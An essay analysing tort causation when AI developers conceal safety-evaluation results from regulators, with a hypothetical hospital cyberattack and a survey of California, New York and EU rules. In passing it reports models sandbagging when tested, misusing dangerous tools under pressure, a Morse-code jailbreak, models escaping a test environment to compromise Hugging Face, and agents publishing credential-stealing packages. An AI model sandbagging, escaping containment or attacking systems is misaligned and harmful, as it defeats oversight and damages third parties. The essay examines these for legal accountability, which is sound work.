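# Legal causation and liability for concealing AI safety evaluation results

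## How hiding an AI safety test result can lead to a legal claim

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangers and share some of the results with regulators, customers and the public. If a company hides a result and someone is later harmed, the victim may sue for damages under tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as almost certain that tort liability of some kind already applies to the most advanced developers for at least some harms. Courts or legislatures will have to settle the details.

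The main difficulty is causation, because a hidden test result injures nobody by itself. It keeps information from someone else, often a government agency, and the victim must then argue that the agency would have intervened had it known. This is a counterfactual claim about a decision that no official ever made. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) already counts the link between a developer's conduct, a model's behaviour and a particular injury among the hard parts of suing an AI company, and a claim that depends on a regulator's response adds another link to prove.

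### What the tests measure and who sees the results

A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what the model can do when testers try hard to draw it out. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model for writing software, compares that model's scores on biology tests with those of human experts and rival models. On one virology test, the experts scored 22 percent and a rival model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 40.7 percent.

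Other evaluations measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the choice. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated dangerous tools to see whether they would use them. Under pressure, the models frequently did, even when they could not have done the same thing without the tools. Developers need both kinds of test, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), because capability tests identify a hazard and propensity tests help to judge how likely it is to cause harm. Developers also test their safeguards, the filters and trained refusals meant to stop a model from helping an attacker. Companies that sign the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recognise the importance of continuously checking that such measures work.

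All of these tests miss things. The 2025 Singapore document mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and perform below their actual ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this problem among its research priorities. A developer can therefore honestly report a reassuring result that is wrong. Concealment requires a difference between what the developer found and what it told someone entitled to the truth, so an inaccurate report isn't enough by itself.

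Developers keep much of what they find private. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes testing procedures at frontier companies as often highly opaque. Outside evaluators do some of the testing, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The public gets a model card, which the developer publishes alongside the model. Regulators also get some results. In the EU, these go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission's powers to request information, examine models and recall them began on 2 August 2026, under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to a summary by the Georgetown research centre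 CSET, cyberattack is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the code.

### Four ways to keep a danger from a regulator

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a test in which its model defeats its own safeguards against cyberattack in 12 of 100 trials, but tells the regulator that the figure was 1 in 100. An attacker later uses the model against a hospital, causing $10 million in harm to patients and damage to equipment. A claim for lost revenue alone would face a separate obstacle. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction, cite a 2019 decision that a defendant had no duty to guard against purely economic loss.

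The developer in this case made a false report. It knew one number and gave another.

Suppose instead that it had sent in its paperwork without mentioning the test. Under judge-made law, that omission is much less likely to create liability than a lie. The California Supreme Court noted in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist.* (1997) that nondisclosure alone does not create liability without some special relationship between the parties. A disclosure statute can change that by making silence a breach.

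Or suppose that the developer had also run an easier set of 100 trials, in which the safeguards failed once, and had submitted only that set. Every figure in the report would be accurate, but the reporting would be selective. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, names selective testing and disclosure as a problem, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably.

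The California Supreme Court's decision in *Randi W.* suggests how a court might treat selective disclosure of test results. Three school districts had written warm references for a former employee while allegedly knowing of complaints about his sexual misconduct with pupils. Another district hired him, and he allegedly molested a 13-year-old student there. The letters didn't mention the complaints, but all seven justices regarded them as misleading half-truths, because a writer who chooses to vouch for someone must also disclose facts that materially qualify the praise. The girl had never seen the letters, but it was enough that the district that hired him had relied on them. The court limited this duty towards third parties to cases of physical injury, absent a special relationship, and it ruled on the pleadings, with the allegations assumed true. Still, on this reasoning, a developer that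 volunteers the easy trials and withholds the hard ones looks closer to lying than to staying silent. The court also observed that the districts could have avoided liability by sending a "no comment" letter, so a developer with no statutory duty to report might decide to disclose nothing.

A developer that decides not to test has no result to conceal. The nearest precedent, *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, is discouraging for victims. The British Geological Survey had tested well water in Bangladesh for several elements but not for arsenic. Between 35 and 77 million people were at risk of drinking contaminated water. A man who said he had arsenic poisoning sued the survey's parent body, arguing that the survey's report had induced the health authorities not to act. The House of Lords (2006), then the United Kingdom's highest court, called the claim hopeless. Nobody had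 asked the survey to check whether the water was fit to drink, and its report clearly listed the elements it had tested for.

An AI developer would probably find it harder than the defendant in *Sutradhar* to argue that it lacked control over the danger. Lord Hoffmann explained in that case that a duty of care requires "a measure of control over and responsibility for the potentially dangerous situation" (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, *Duty of care owed by UK ship agent to Bangladeshi worker?*, 2020). Aid organisations, not the defendant, had put in the wells, whereas an AI developer builds the model itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that a company is liable under existing law if it releases a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse. But that claim would be based on careless release, so it wouldn't require the company to have hidden a test result.

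### What the victim has to prove

The most likely claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Open Casebook, a teaching resource for law students, lists five elements of negligence: duty, breach, cause, proximate cause and harm.

The judge decides whether the developer owed the patients a duty. California starts from a general duty of ordinary care towards others, but under authorities collected by the Judicial Council of California, a defendant need not protect people from a third party's conduct unless there is a special relationship, and the attacker is a third party. The patients would presumably reply that the developer helped to create the danger. They could also cite *Randi W.*, where the duty was not to misrepresent facts when doing so put others at foreseeable risk of physical injury.

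Breach means falling short of the standard of care. Showing that rivals also distort their test results would not settle whether the developer breached that standard, because American courts ask whether a practice was reasonable, even if it was common. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat inadequate because it lacked a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one.

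Courts usually decide the third element, factual cause, by asking whether the harm would have happened without the conduct (the but-for test). Proximate cause also requires that the harm be a foreseeable and sufficiently close result of the conduct. The attack on the hospital may count as an intervening cause, a later act that cuts off the first wrongdoer's liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) anticipates that developers will use this defence against victims of "jailbreaks", in which a user tricks a model into bypassing its safeguards, and argues that it should succeed only when the jailbreak was sophisticated. The modern trend, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is to let third-party misuse block liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. A developer whose concealed evaluation showed its safeguards failing 12 times in 100 will therefore struggle to argue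 that their failure was unforeseeable. It might still escape liability in some states, because courts have at times shielded gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable.

The patients must prove all this on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, an instruction for juries in US federal courts, defines this as "more probably true than not true". If the evidence is equally balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses, as New Jersey Courts' *Preponderance of the Evidence (short version)* (1998) states. In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case, Lord Hoffmann explained that the law works with only two values, 0 and 1, so a fact that might have happened counts as 0 unless the party with the burden proves it. Under this ordinary rule, the hospital's victims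 recover either $10 million or nothing. *In re B* also rejected the idea that a more serious accusation needs stronger proof, so in England patients face the same standard whether they accuse a developer of lying to a regulator or of making a careless mistake.

A regulator can fine a developer for breaking a reporting rule whether or not anyone was hurt. The false report of 1 in 100 would have been punishable even if no one had attacked the hospital. But the fine goes to the government, so patients who want compensation must show a causal link between the false report and their injuries.

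### The chain that runs through the regulator

That connection has four links, and the claim fails if any one of them does:

1. The regulator would have received the true result and understood it.
2. It would have acted in time.
3. Its action would have removed the danger.
4. The harm would then not have occurred.

The second link depends on what the regulator would have done had it received the concealed result. The half-truth claim in *Randi W.* was easier to make because the district acted on the letters by hiring the man. The court adopted rules from the Restatement, a widely used summary of American tort law, that refer to an act done or action taken in reliance on a false statement. An agency that grants a licence after reading "1 in 100" has acted. It is less clear that an agency has acted if it reads the same figure and leaves the model alone, since the victim's complaint is then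 that the concealment kept the agency from intervening.

The girl in *Randi W.* had a second claim of this kind, that the districts had broken a statute requiring them to report suspected child abuse. Four justices rejected it because they read the statute as protecting only children in the care of whoever had to report. Justice Kennard, writing for the other three, would have let it proceed. Kennard thought it reasonably probable that a report would have led to the man's prosecution or the loss of his teaching credential, and he would then never have held the job that gave him access to the girl. Kennard could cover most of the causal chain this briefly because the court was assuming that the allegations were true, whereas at a trial each step would have needed evidence.

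In the hospital case, receiving the report is the easier part of the first link, and interpreting it is harder. Whether 12 failures in 100 is alarming depends on what the model had to do in the trials and how hard the testers pushed it, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators to have significantly less information and technical competence than the companies they oversee. Regulators would then need the legal power to act, the will to use it, and enough time before the attack, which might have come a year after the report or the following weekend.

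Even if an agency had acted, it might have acted weakly, by asking for more tests or ordering a patch that attackers soon bypassed. A recall might have achieved little if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks as spreading irreversibly once weights are released.

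The last link concerns the attacker, who might have used a different model. According to the same document, openly downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a substitute may have been available. A skilled attacker might also have managed without any model. Van der Merwe and colleagues avoid this problem in their hypothetical case about a destructive computer worm by stipulating that the culprit could not have built or used the worm without the model, or if the model had reasonably effective safeguards. The hospital's patients would have to prove the same about their attacker.

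## The but-for test and what to imagine in place of the concealment

A victim can prove that a defendant did wrong and still fail the but-for test, because the harm would have happened anyway. *Seth Doull & another vs. Anna C. Foster & another* (Kafker, 2021), a decision of the highest court in Massachusetts, upheld such a verdict. A nurse practitioner examined Laura Doull three times in the spring of 2011 for shortness of breath and blamed asthma and allergies. Doull had blood clots in her lungs, and in 2015 she died of complications from a disease that such clots can cause. A defence expert testified that the clots were already chronic and that a diagnosis that spring would have changed nothing. The jury found that the nurse practitioner had negligently missed the clots but that her negligence had not caused the death.

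The jurors in that case had to imagine that the nurse got the diagnosis right. *If* (Strassfeld 1992), a law review article about counterfactuals, describes this as removing the wrongful act from the past and playing out a different history. But something has to replace the removed act. The replacement is obvious after a missed diagnosis, but there are at least four candidates after a false report to a regulator, and the victims' chances of winning depend heavily on which one the court picks.

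### Four versions of the hospital case

If the developer had reported truthfully, the regulator would have read "12 in 100" instead of the false "1 in 100". The patients win if they can show that the regulator would then have stepped in soon enough and firmly enough to stop the attack.

If the lie is replaced with silence, the regulator reads nothing about the test. A regulator that took no action after reading "1 in 100" might well have taken none after reading nothing, in which case the lie made no difference. The patients' best reply is that the regulator would have asked about a gap in the paperwork, and that the reassuring figure kept it from asking.

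If the developer had never run the test, nobody would have known the failure rate, so the regulator would have had no result to act on and the attack would probably have happened anyway. The patients would almost certainly lose, unless the regulator would have insisted on a test.

The patients' case is easiest if we imagine that the developer repaired the safeguards before releasing the model. The regulator's response then doesn't matter, and the patients need to show only that a repair was possible and would have stopped this attacker.

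### Imagining that the developer obeyed the rule it broke

Courts usually choose between such versions by imagining that the defendant complied with the duty it breached. If a driver was speeding, they ask whether the collision would have happened at a reasonable speed. The legal scholar Robert Cole proposed asking instead what the defendant would actually have done if it had not done wrong, but Strassfeld, following another scholar, Richard Wright, rejects this. On their view, the test is meant to isolate the effect of the wrongful part of the conduct, not to predict what would most likely have happened otherwise. So it doesn't matter that a developer willing to lie about its results would probably have found some other way to hide them.

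The court also changes as little else as it can. Strassfeld's speeding driver, once slowed to the legal limit, does not become more careful in other ways, although the lower speed does leave more time to notice a child running into the road. In the hospital case, the court would change "1" to "12" in the report and leave the company's other habits alone. It would therefore not imagine that the company had repaired the model, at least in a claim about concealment. The patients could raise what a repair would have achieved only by suing over the model's careless release.

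When an unlicensed person causes an accident, courts should ask what would have happened if the person had held a licence. Often the accident would have happened anyway. Some courts have mistakenly asked what would have happened if the person had not done the activity at all. The patients would make a similar mistake if they argued that an honest developer would never have released the model, because the rule the developer broke required only an honest report.

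What to imagine in place of the concealment therefore depends on what the duty requires. Where a statute requires developers to submit their evaluation results, the only way to comply is to report 12 in 100. The developer can't argue that it would have stayed silent instead, because silence would also have been a breach. Where the only duty is not to lie, the developer can argue that it would lawfully have said nothing. A duty to report thus supports the stronger claim, if a court reads the statute as protecting people like the patients. The majority in *Randi W.* read California's child-abuse reporting statute too narrowly to protect the plaintiff.

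Judge MacKinnon's dissent in *Tiidee Products*, an American labour case, shows how a claim can fail because the duty that was breached required little. An employer had refused to bargain in good faith with its workers' union. MacKinnon pointed out that the law required bargaining, not agreement, and concluded that such a hostile company would probably have agreed to nothing, so in his view the workers had lost nothing. Strassfeld thinks this was only partly right, because good faith requires at least a partly open mind, but accepts that the court should not imagine a friendlier employer than the law demanded.

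Developers who lied when they had no duty to report could be in a worse position than this suggests, because of a securities case, *In re Vivendi, S.A. Secs. Litig* (2016). Investors sued Vivendi, a French media conglomerate, over misstatements that had allegedly kept its share price too high. According to Troutman's *Second Circuit Relaxes Burden for Proving Price Impact, Loss Causation*, the company argued that some of its statements had only maintained an inflated price, which would have persisted if it had exercised its right to say nothing. The federal appeals court in New York rejected that argument in an opinion by Judge Livingston. In a passage quoted by the legal news site Mondaq, the court held that once a company chooses to speak, the comparison is with "what would have happened if it had spoken truthfully".

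On this reasoning, a developer that volunteers "1 in 100" gives up the defence that it could have kept quiet. The court also doubted that silence would have been neutral. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Paul Weiss Discusses "Price Maintenance" Ruling in Securities Fraud Case* (2016) reports its observation that an inflated price may fall when a company stays silent as concern grows. A regulator already worried about cyberattacks might likewise have taken a missing result as a bad sign. But *Vivendi* concerned share prices and federal securities law, and a state court hearing a negligence claim about injured patients would be free to ignore it. The patients would not need the analogy if they could point to a reporting statute.

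### Four likely links can make an unlikely chain

If the court accepts the truthful report as the alternative, the patients still have to show the chain of events through which the report would have prevented the harm to the hospital. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the links above it held.

| Link | Probability of this link | Probability that the chain has held so far |
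|---|---|---|
| The regulator receives the true result and understands it | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The regulator acts in time | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Its action removes the danger | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| The harm then does not occur | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Each link is much more likely than not, but the whole chain is slightly less likely than not. On the balance of probabilities, the patients recover nothing unless the court awards damages in proportion to the chance they lost. If the probability that the regulator would have understood the result rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the product becomes 0.52 and the patients recover $10 million. No witness could defend an estimate that precise. With four equally likely links, each would need a probability of just over 0.84 for the chain to exceed one half.

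The developer's lawyers might try to make the chain look weaker by dividing it into more steps. They could split "the regulator acts in time" into opening the file, consulting a specialist, drafting an order and issuing it. This shouldn't change the answer. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, quote the evidence scholar Richard Friedman's point that dividing a claim differently doesn't change its substance, and so doesn't change its probability. An official who has already drafted an order will very probably issue it, so the added steps have high probabilities.

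The patients can also argue that the product covers only the scenarios in which the regulator's action saves the hospital. A truthful report might have helped in another way, for example by leading the developer to patch the model once "12 in 100" was on file. If there was even a 3 percent chance of such a rescue in the scenarios where the regulator's action would not have saved the hospital, the total probability comes to 0.505. The patients would need evidence for the 3 percent.

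### Whether anyone multiplies

Evidence scholars call this difficulty the conjunction problem and usually discuss it in connection with the separate elements of a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists it among the standing challenges to treating legal proof as a matter of probability. In an example from Saul Levmore's *Conjunction and Aggregation*, a plaintiff proves one element to a probability of 0.7 and another to 0.6. The product is 0.42, but most lawyers who have considered the matter read typical jury instructions as requiring a verdict for the plaintiff. Kevin Clermont's *Death of Paradox* (2013) describes jurors as going element by element. Once they find an element probable, they are supposed to treat it as established, suppress any remaining doubts and move on.

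Schwartz and Sober think this misreads most of the instructions. They argue that a plaintiff must prove every element to win, but that logic doesn't make this sufficient, and the claim as a whole must also be more likely than not. They examined standard civil instructions from 47 American jurisdictions and found only 11 that told jurors to find for the plaintiff once each element had met the standard. The forms on which jurors record their answers complicate this finding, because some can be read as telling jurors to reach a verdict element by element.

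The hospital's patients may gain little from this debate, because all four of their links belong to a single element, factual cause. Even a jury that considers each element separately has to decide whether the harm would have happened without the lie, and 0.49 means it probably would have.

Some of the proposed solutions would help the patients if courts applied them within an element. Clermont wants to replace multiplication with a rule from fuzzy logic, under which a combination gets the same score as its lowest-scoring part. The chain would then score 0.8. Schwartz and Sober object that in one of Clermont's examples the rule works only by rounding a 0.7 up to certainty.

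Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo would have jurors compare the two sides' explanations and pick the more plausible one. The outcome then depends heavily on how specific the developer's explanation has to be. In the invented example, the patients' explanation, that the chain would have held, has a probability of 0.49. The most likely single way for the chain to break is that the regulator understands the result but fails to act in time, which has a probability of 0.18. The patients win easily if the developer has to rely on that explanation, but the developer wins if it is allowed to say only that the chain would have broken somewhere, which has a probability of 0.51.

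In practice, almost nobody multiplies the probabilities. Schwartz and Sober call cases of juries doing so, or of judges telling them to, "virtually unheard of". Judges who find the facts themselves seem reluctant to do it too. In a case about a young woman killed in an air crash, the trial judge found that she would have become a legislative analyst instead of going to law school, and then settled her starting salary, her promotions, when she would have had children and how long she would have worked part-time. Strassfeld describes these as findings made one after another, with no sign that the judge discounted the later ones for doubts about the earlier ones. However, the judge was calculating damages, and courts tolerate more guesswork about the size of a loss than about who caused it.

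Experiments suggest that ordinary people don't multiply either. *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine 2024) reports four studies of how lay people combine the elements of a civil claim. Most participants averaged the strength of the elements, and fewer than 10 percent multiplied. In one study, participants gave equivalent answers whether a case had two elements or four. The average of the four links in the hospital case is 0.84, so jurors who reasoned this way would readily find for the patients. Irvine tested elements, not links in a causal chain, but there is no obvious reason people would multiply within an element when they don't multiply across elements. The developer's lawyers could try to teach jurors to multiply, since a short tutorial on probability made Irvine's participants more likely to do so.

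A judge who never lets the jury decide is probably a bigger danger to the patients than a juror who multiplies the probabilities of each step. Strassfeld, who is generally sympathetic to counterfactual claims, in effect applies the multiplication rule without numbers, advising little confidence in claims that depend on a long series of uncertain events, even when each step is likely.

### When another cause would have been enough

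The but-for test gives the wrong answer when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so neither counts as a cause under the test, and two people who carelessly lit them would both escape liability.

American courts long dealt with such cases by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in producing the harm. As Kafker recounts, the first two versions of the Restatement introduced this test for situations like the two fires, but then used the phrase for negligence in general while still requiring but-for causation in most cases, which caused confusion. The torts scholar Leon Green favoured the test because he thought it would let courts concentrate on what did happen and stop asking what would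 have happened.

Strassfeld argues that the substantial factor test requires more counterfactuals than the but-for test, because jurors deciding how substantial a cause was would have to compare what would have happened without it with what would have happened without each of the others. If they skip the comparison, they are choosing a culprit on grounds unrelated to causation. Green eventually lost faith in the test too. Massachusetts abandoned it in the Doull case, and the Massachusetts Bar Association (2021) explains that jurors there are now told they need not apply the but-for test in the rare case with several sufficient causes. Creedon and Gazda (2021), in *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*, note that the court did not change the rule for toxic exposure cases, where it may be impossible to tell which exposure made the victim ill.

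Wright's alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. Each fire, together with the flammable house, was enough to burn the house down without the other fire. Both fires are causes because each was a necessary part of its own set.

The NESS test also works when one cause takes effect before another can. A shoots B dead just as B is about to drink tea that C has poisoned. Without the shot, the poison would have killed B, so the shot is not a cause of B's death under the but-for test. Under the NESS test, the shot is a cause and the poison is not, because B never drank the tea.

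These ideas would help the patients if two developers had lied about two models and the attacker had used both when either would have been enough. Each developer would blame the other, and a court could treat them like the people who lit the fires. But these ideas don't help if the regulator would have done nothing even with a true report. A fire can burn down a house on its own, but a false report makes a difference only if a true one would have led somebody to act. If the regulator would have ignored "12 in 100", then the model, the attacker and an idle regulator were enough to produce the harm, and the lie was not a necessary part of that set. If no official ever opened the file, the false figure is much like the tea that B never drank. So applying the NESS test to concealment still requires asking what the regulator would have done. Another AI model that the attacker could have used instead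 fits more easily into Wright's scheme, because it resembles C's poison.

### Why courts answer some counterfactual questions and refuse others

Strassfeld finds no consistent principle in when courts are willing to answer counterfactual questions. Judges often don't notice that they are answering one, and when they do, they tend to lose confidence. Strassfeld calls the two extremes "bravado" and "dread".

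A federal appeals court showed bravado about hypothetical questions when it told officials to determine whether a disabled coal miner who also smoked heavily would have become totally disabled if he had never worked in a mine. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles American labour disputes, showed dread of such questions when it refused to compensate workers whose employers would not bargain, partly because it saw no way of knowing what contract the two sides would have reached.

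Sometimes a court calls only one side's counterfactual speculative. In an 1885 Louisiana case, a woman sued a railway after she hurried out of a lit waiting room and fell on its unlit steps. The railway argued that she might have fallen even in broad daylight. The court dismissed this as fanciful, although its own conclusion, that light would have prevented the fall, was just as hypothetical. Other courts have rejected very similar claims because they considered the victim's account speculative.

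According to Strassfeld, courts are most confident when they can rely on a law of nature, as when an engineer testifies that a stronger car frame would have kept out a pole. Predictions about groups rest on analogy and statistics. Predictions about an individual's choice require detailed knowledge of that person's character and past behaviour, which courts seldom have. A claim about how a regulator would have responded needs this less reliable kind of evidence, while a claim that a repaired safeguard would have blocked an attack is closer to the engineer's testimony.

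Several scholars would prefer courts to avoid such questions. James Henderson argues that liability rules should not raise them unless necessary, because proof otherwise gives way to speculation. John Leubsdorf compares some of the more precise answers to a treatise on the habits of unicorns. Experimental evidence also suggests that hypothetical alternatives can distort awards. Two psychologists told participants about a man who survived a plane crash but died of exposure while walking to get help. Participants awarded substantially more if he died a quarter of a mile from safety than if he died 75 miles away, although his loss was the same. Patients attacked the day before a planned inspection might benefit from the same bias. Wright is more optimistic and thinks people's reactions are usually predictable enough.

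Strassfeld answers the sceptics that a court that refuses to ask still decides who bears the loss. When the labour board declined to guess, employers kept the money they had saved by breaking the law. A developer whose lie worked would benefit in the same way if a court declined to guess what the regulator would have done. Strassfeld therefore wants courts to compare the errors they would make by asking with those they would make by refusing, but concedes that in hard cases the comparison will seldom settle much. This is a good argument against dismissing the patients' claim merely because it is hypothetical, but it gives a court little help in deciding whether the claim is true.

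A regulator may be easier to predict than most people. Strassfeld contrasts jurors, who know little about the parties, with the historian Eric McKitrick, who could judge how Abraham Lincoln would have handled the aftermath of the Civil War because Lincoln left so many words and decisions behind. An established agency leaves a similar record. The European Commission has had little time to build one on AI models because its powers over them are so new.

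## What AI regulators are told and what they could do

A truthful report could have led a regulator to stop a dangerous model only if the regulator had the power to do so. As of December 2026, the European Commission has that power over the most capable models on the EU market. California's AI safety law gives state agencies no such power, and neither does New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The patients' case therefore depends on which authority the developer misled.

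California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share much of their wording. The EU's AI Act works through the Commission, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can show they comply.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers using over 10^26 operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
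| Test results to disclose | Public summary by release; summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | The same, with internal-use summaries going to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Under the code, a model report to the AI Office by release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
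| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Victims' right to sue under the law itself | None | None | None |
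| Power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model because of a test result | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

### California can read the result but can't act on it

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services only reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, not a separate copy of the published summaries.

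A bad test score is not a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require that a death, injury or catastrophe has already happened. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. So in California the hospital's developer would probably have lied to the public on its own website.

The developer could argue that SB 53 didn't cover this test. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. The hospital suffered $10 million in harm, and a human attacker was using the model. The patients would reply that the definition concerns what the weakness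 could have led to, and that safeguards that fail 12 times in 100 might also fail in a much larger attack. Their reply seems right, but they would need evidence about what the trials involved.

Even if the law covered the test, an honest disclosure might have been vague. SB 53 requires only a summary of results, and a developer may redact what it publishes where this is necessary to protect cybersecurity or public safety. The developer could argue that publishing a failure rate would attract attackers. It would have to explain the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years, which would preserve the evidence. If the court uses the minimum disclosure required by law as its comparison, the public might never have seen "12 in 100" even if the developer had complied. The patients' best answer is to argue, following the reasoning in *Vivendi*, that because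 this developer chose to publish a number, the court should compare what happened with what would have happened if it had published the right one.

The ban on false statements fits the case better. It also covers misleading statements, so it would apply to a developer that published only the easy trials. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not protect a company that knew the real figure. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and it applies only to large developers.

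The bigger problem for the patients is that SB 53 would not have let the state delay, restrict or withdraw the model even if it had known the truth. The law doesn't even let the Office of Emergency Services demand a follow-up report after an incident, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in its proposals for amending it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies.

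California may get stronger powers. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory outside testing and for authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The changes would not help patients who have already been hurt. The developer's lawyers would probably quote the recommendations as evidence that the state had no shutdown power before then.

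### New York's registration rule is not a licence

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. A law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that the Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Because the Act takes effect only in January 2027, a developer that misreported a test in 2026 did not breach it.

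From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the statement's contents as the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. A developer could therefore file an accurate statement while lying about its tests, so the rule might not have kept the model from the hospital's attacker. The penalty for not filing, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.

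The new office may do more with its rulemaking authority. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office made its first full-time hire in September. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If the attack came early in 2027, though, the patients would have to argue that an office with few staff and no power to stop a release would have understood a technical result and found a way to act on it within weeks.

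The RAISE Act expressly does not create a private right to sue. Under the Act, a developer can still blame someone else for the harm, in this case the attacker or perhaps the hospital's security staff. SB 53 does not give injured people a new claim either, although it lets certain employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Both laws leave existing remedies in place, so the patients can still sue for negligence unless federal law displaces their claim.

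### The Commission can withdraw a model from the European market

The EU's rules make the patients' argument much easier. A developer that signed the code would have had to send the AI Office a report on the model, including its evaluation results, by the time the model went on sale in the EU. Those results should be for the "fully elicited" model, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, so reporting only the easy trials would not be enough. An honest report would have given the "12 in 100" figure to officials who could act on it.

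Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now also fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with the $1 million that California could recover for one false statement.

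However, the Commission does not approve models before release. A developer can submit its report on the day it releases the model, so an attack the following weekend would probably have happened anyway. Officials would also have had milder options than a recall, such as opening a dialogue with the company or asking for better safeguards. The Commission has indicated that companies that sign the code can count on "increased trust", so the developer could argue that officials would have given it time to fix the problem. The patients would answer that a fix would have been enough, provided that it worked and came before the attack.

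If the hospital is in California, withdrawing the model from the European market would not have stopped an attacker using it in the United States. The patients would have to show that the developer would have repaired the model everywhere, which is plausible if one version serves all customers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that EU regulators may share information about incidents with their American counterparts, but a Californian official who was warned would still have had no power to withdraw the model.

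The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, including those that indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health or property. The hospital attack might well qualify. A report of the attack could not have prevented it, so this duty would help the patients only if the developer had hidden an earlier incident involving the same weakness.

### Models still in internal testing

It is much less certain that the EU regime applies when a model does damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so on a literal reading it would not have covered an incident involving only that model.

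OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on 9 July, during the incident, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks it is the more natural trigger for the reporting duty. The institute argues that once Sol had brought the incident within the Act, the report had to cover the internal model as well. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded a software registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

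A second dispute is over what counts as serious. The Act's definition was written for finished AI systems, and "property" in it seems to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and the code contains similar wording, but neither binds a court.

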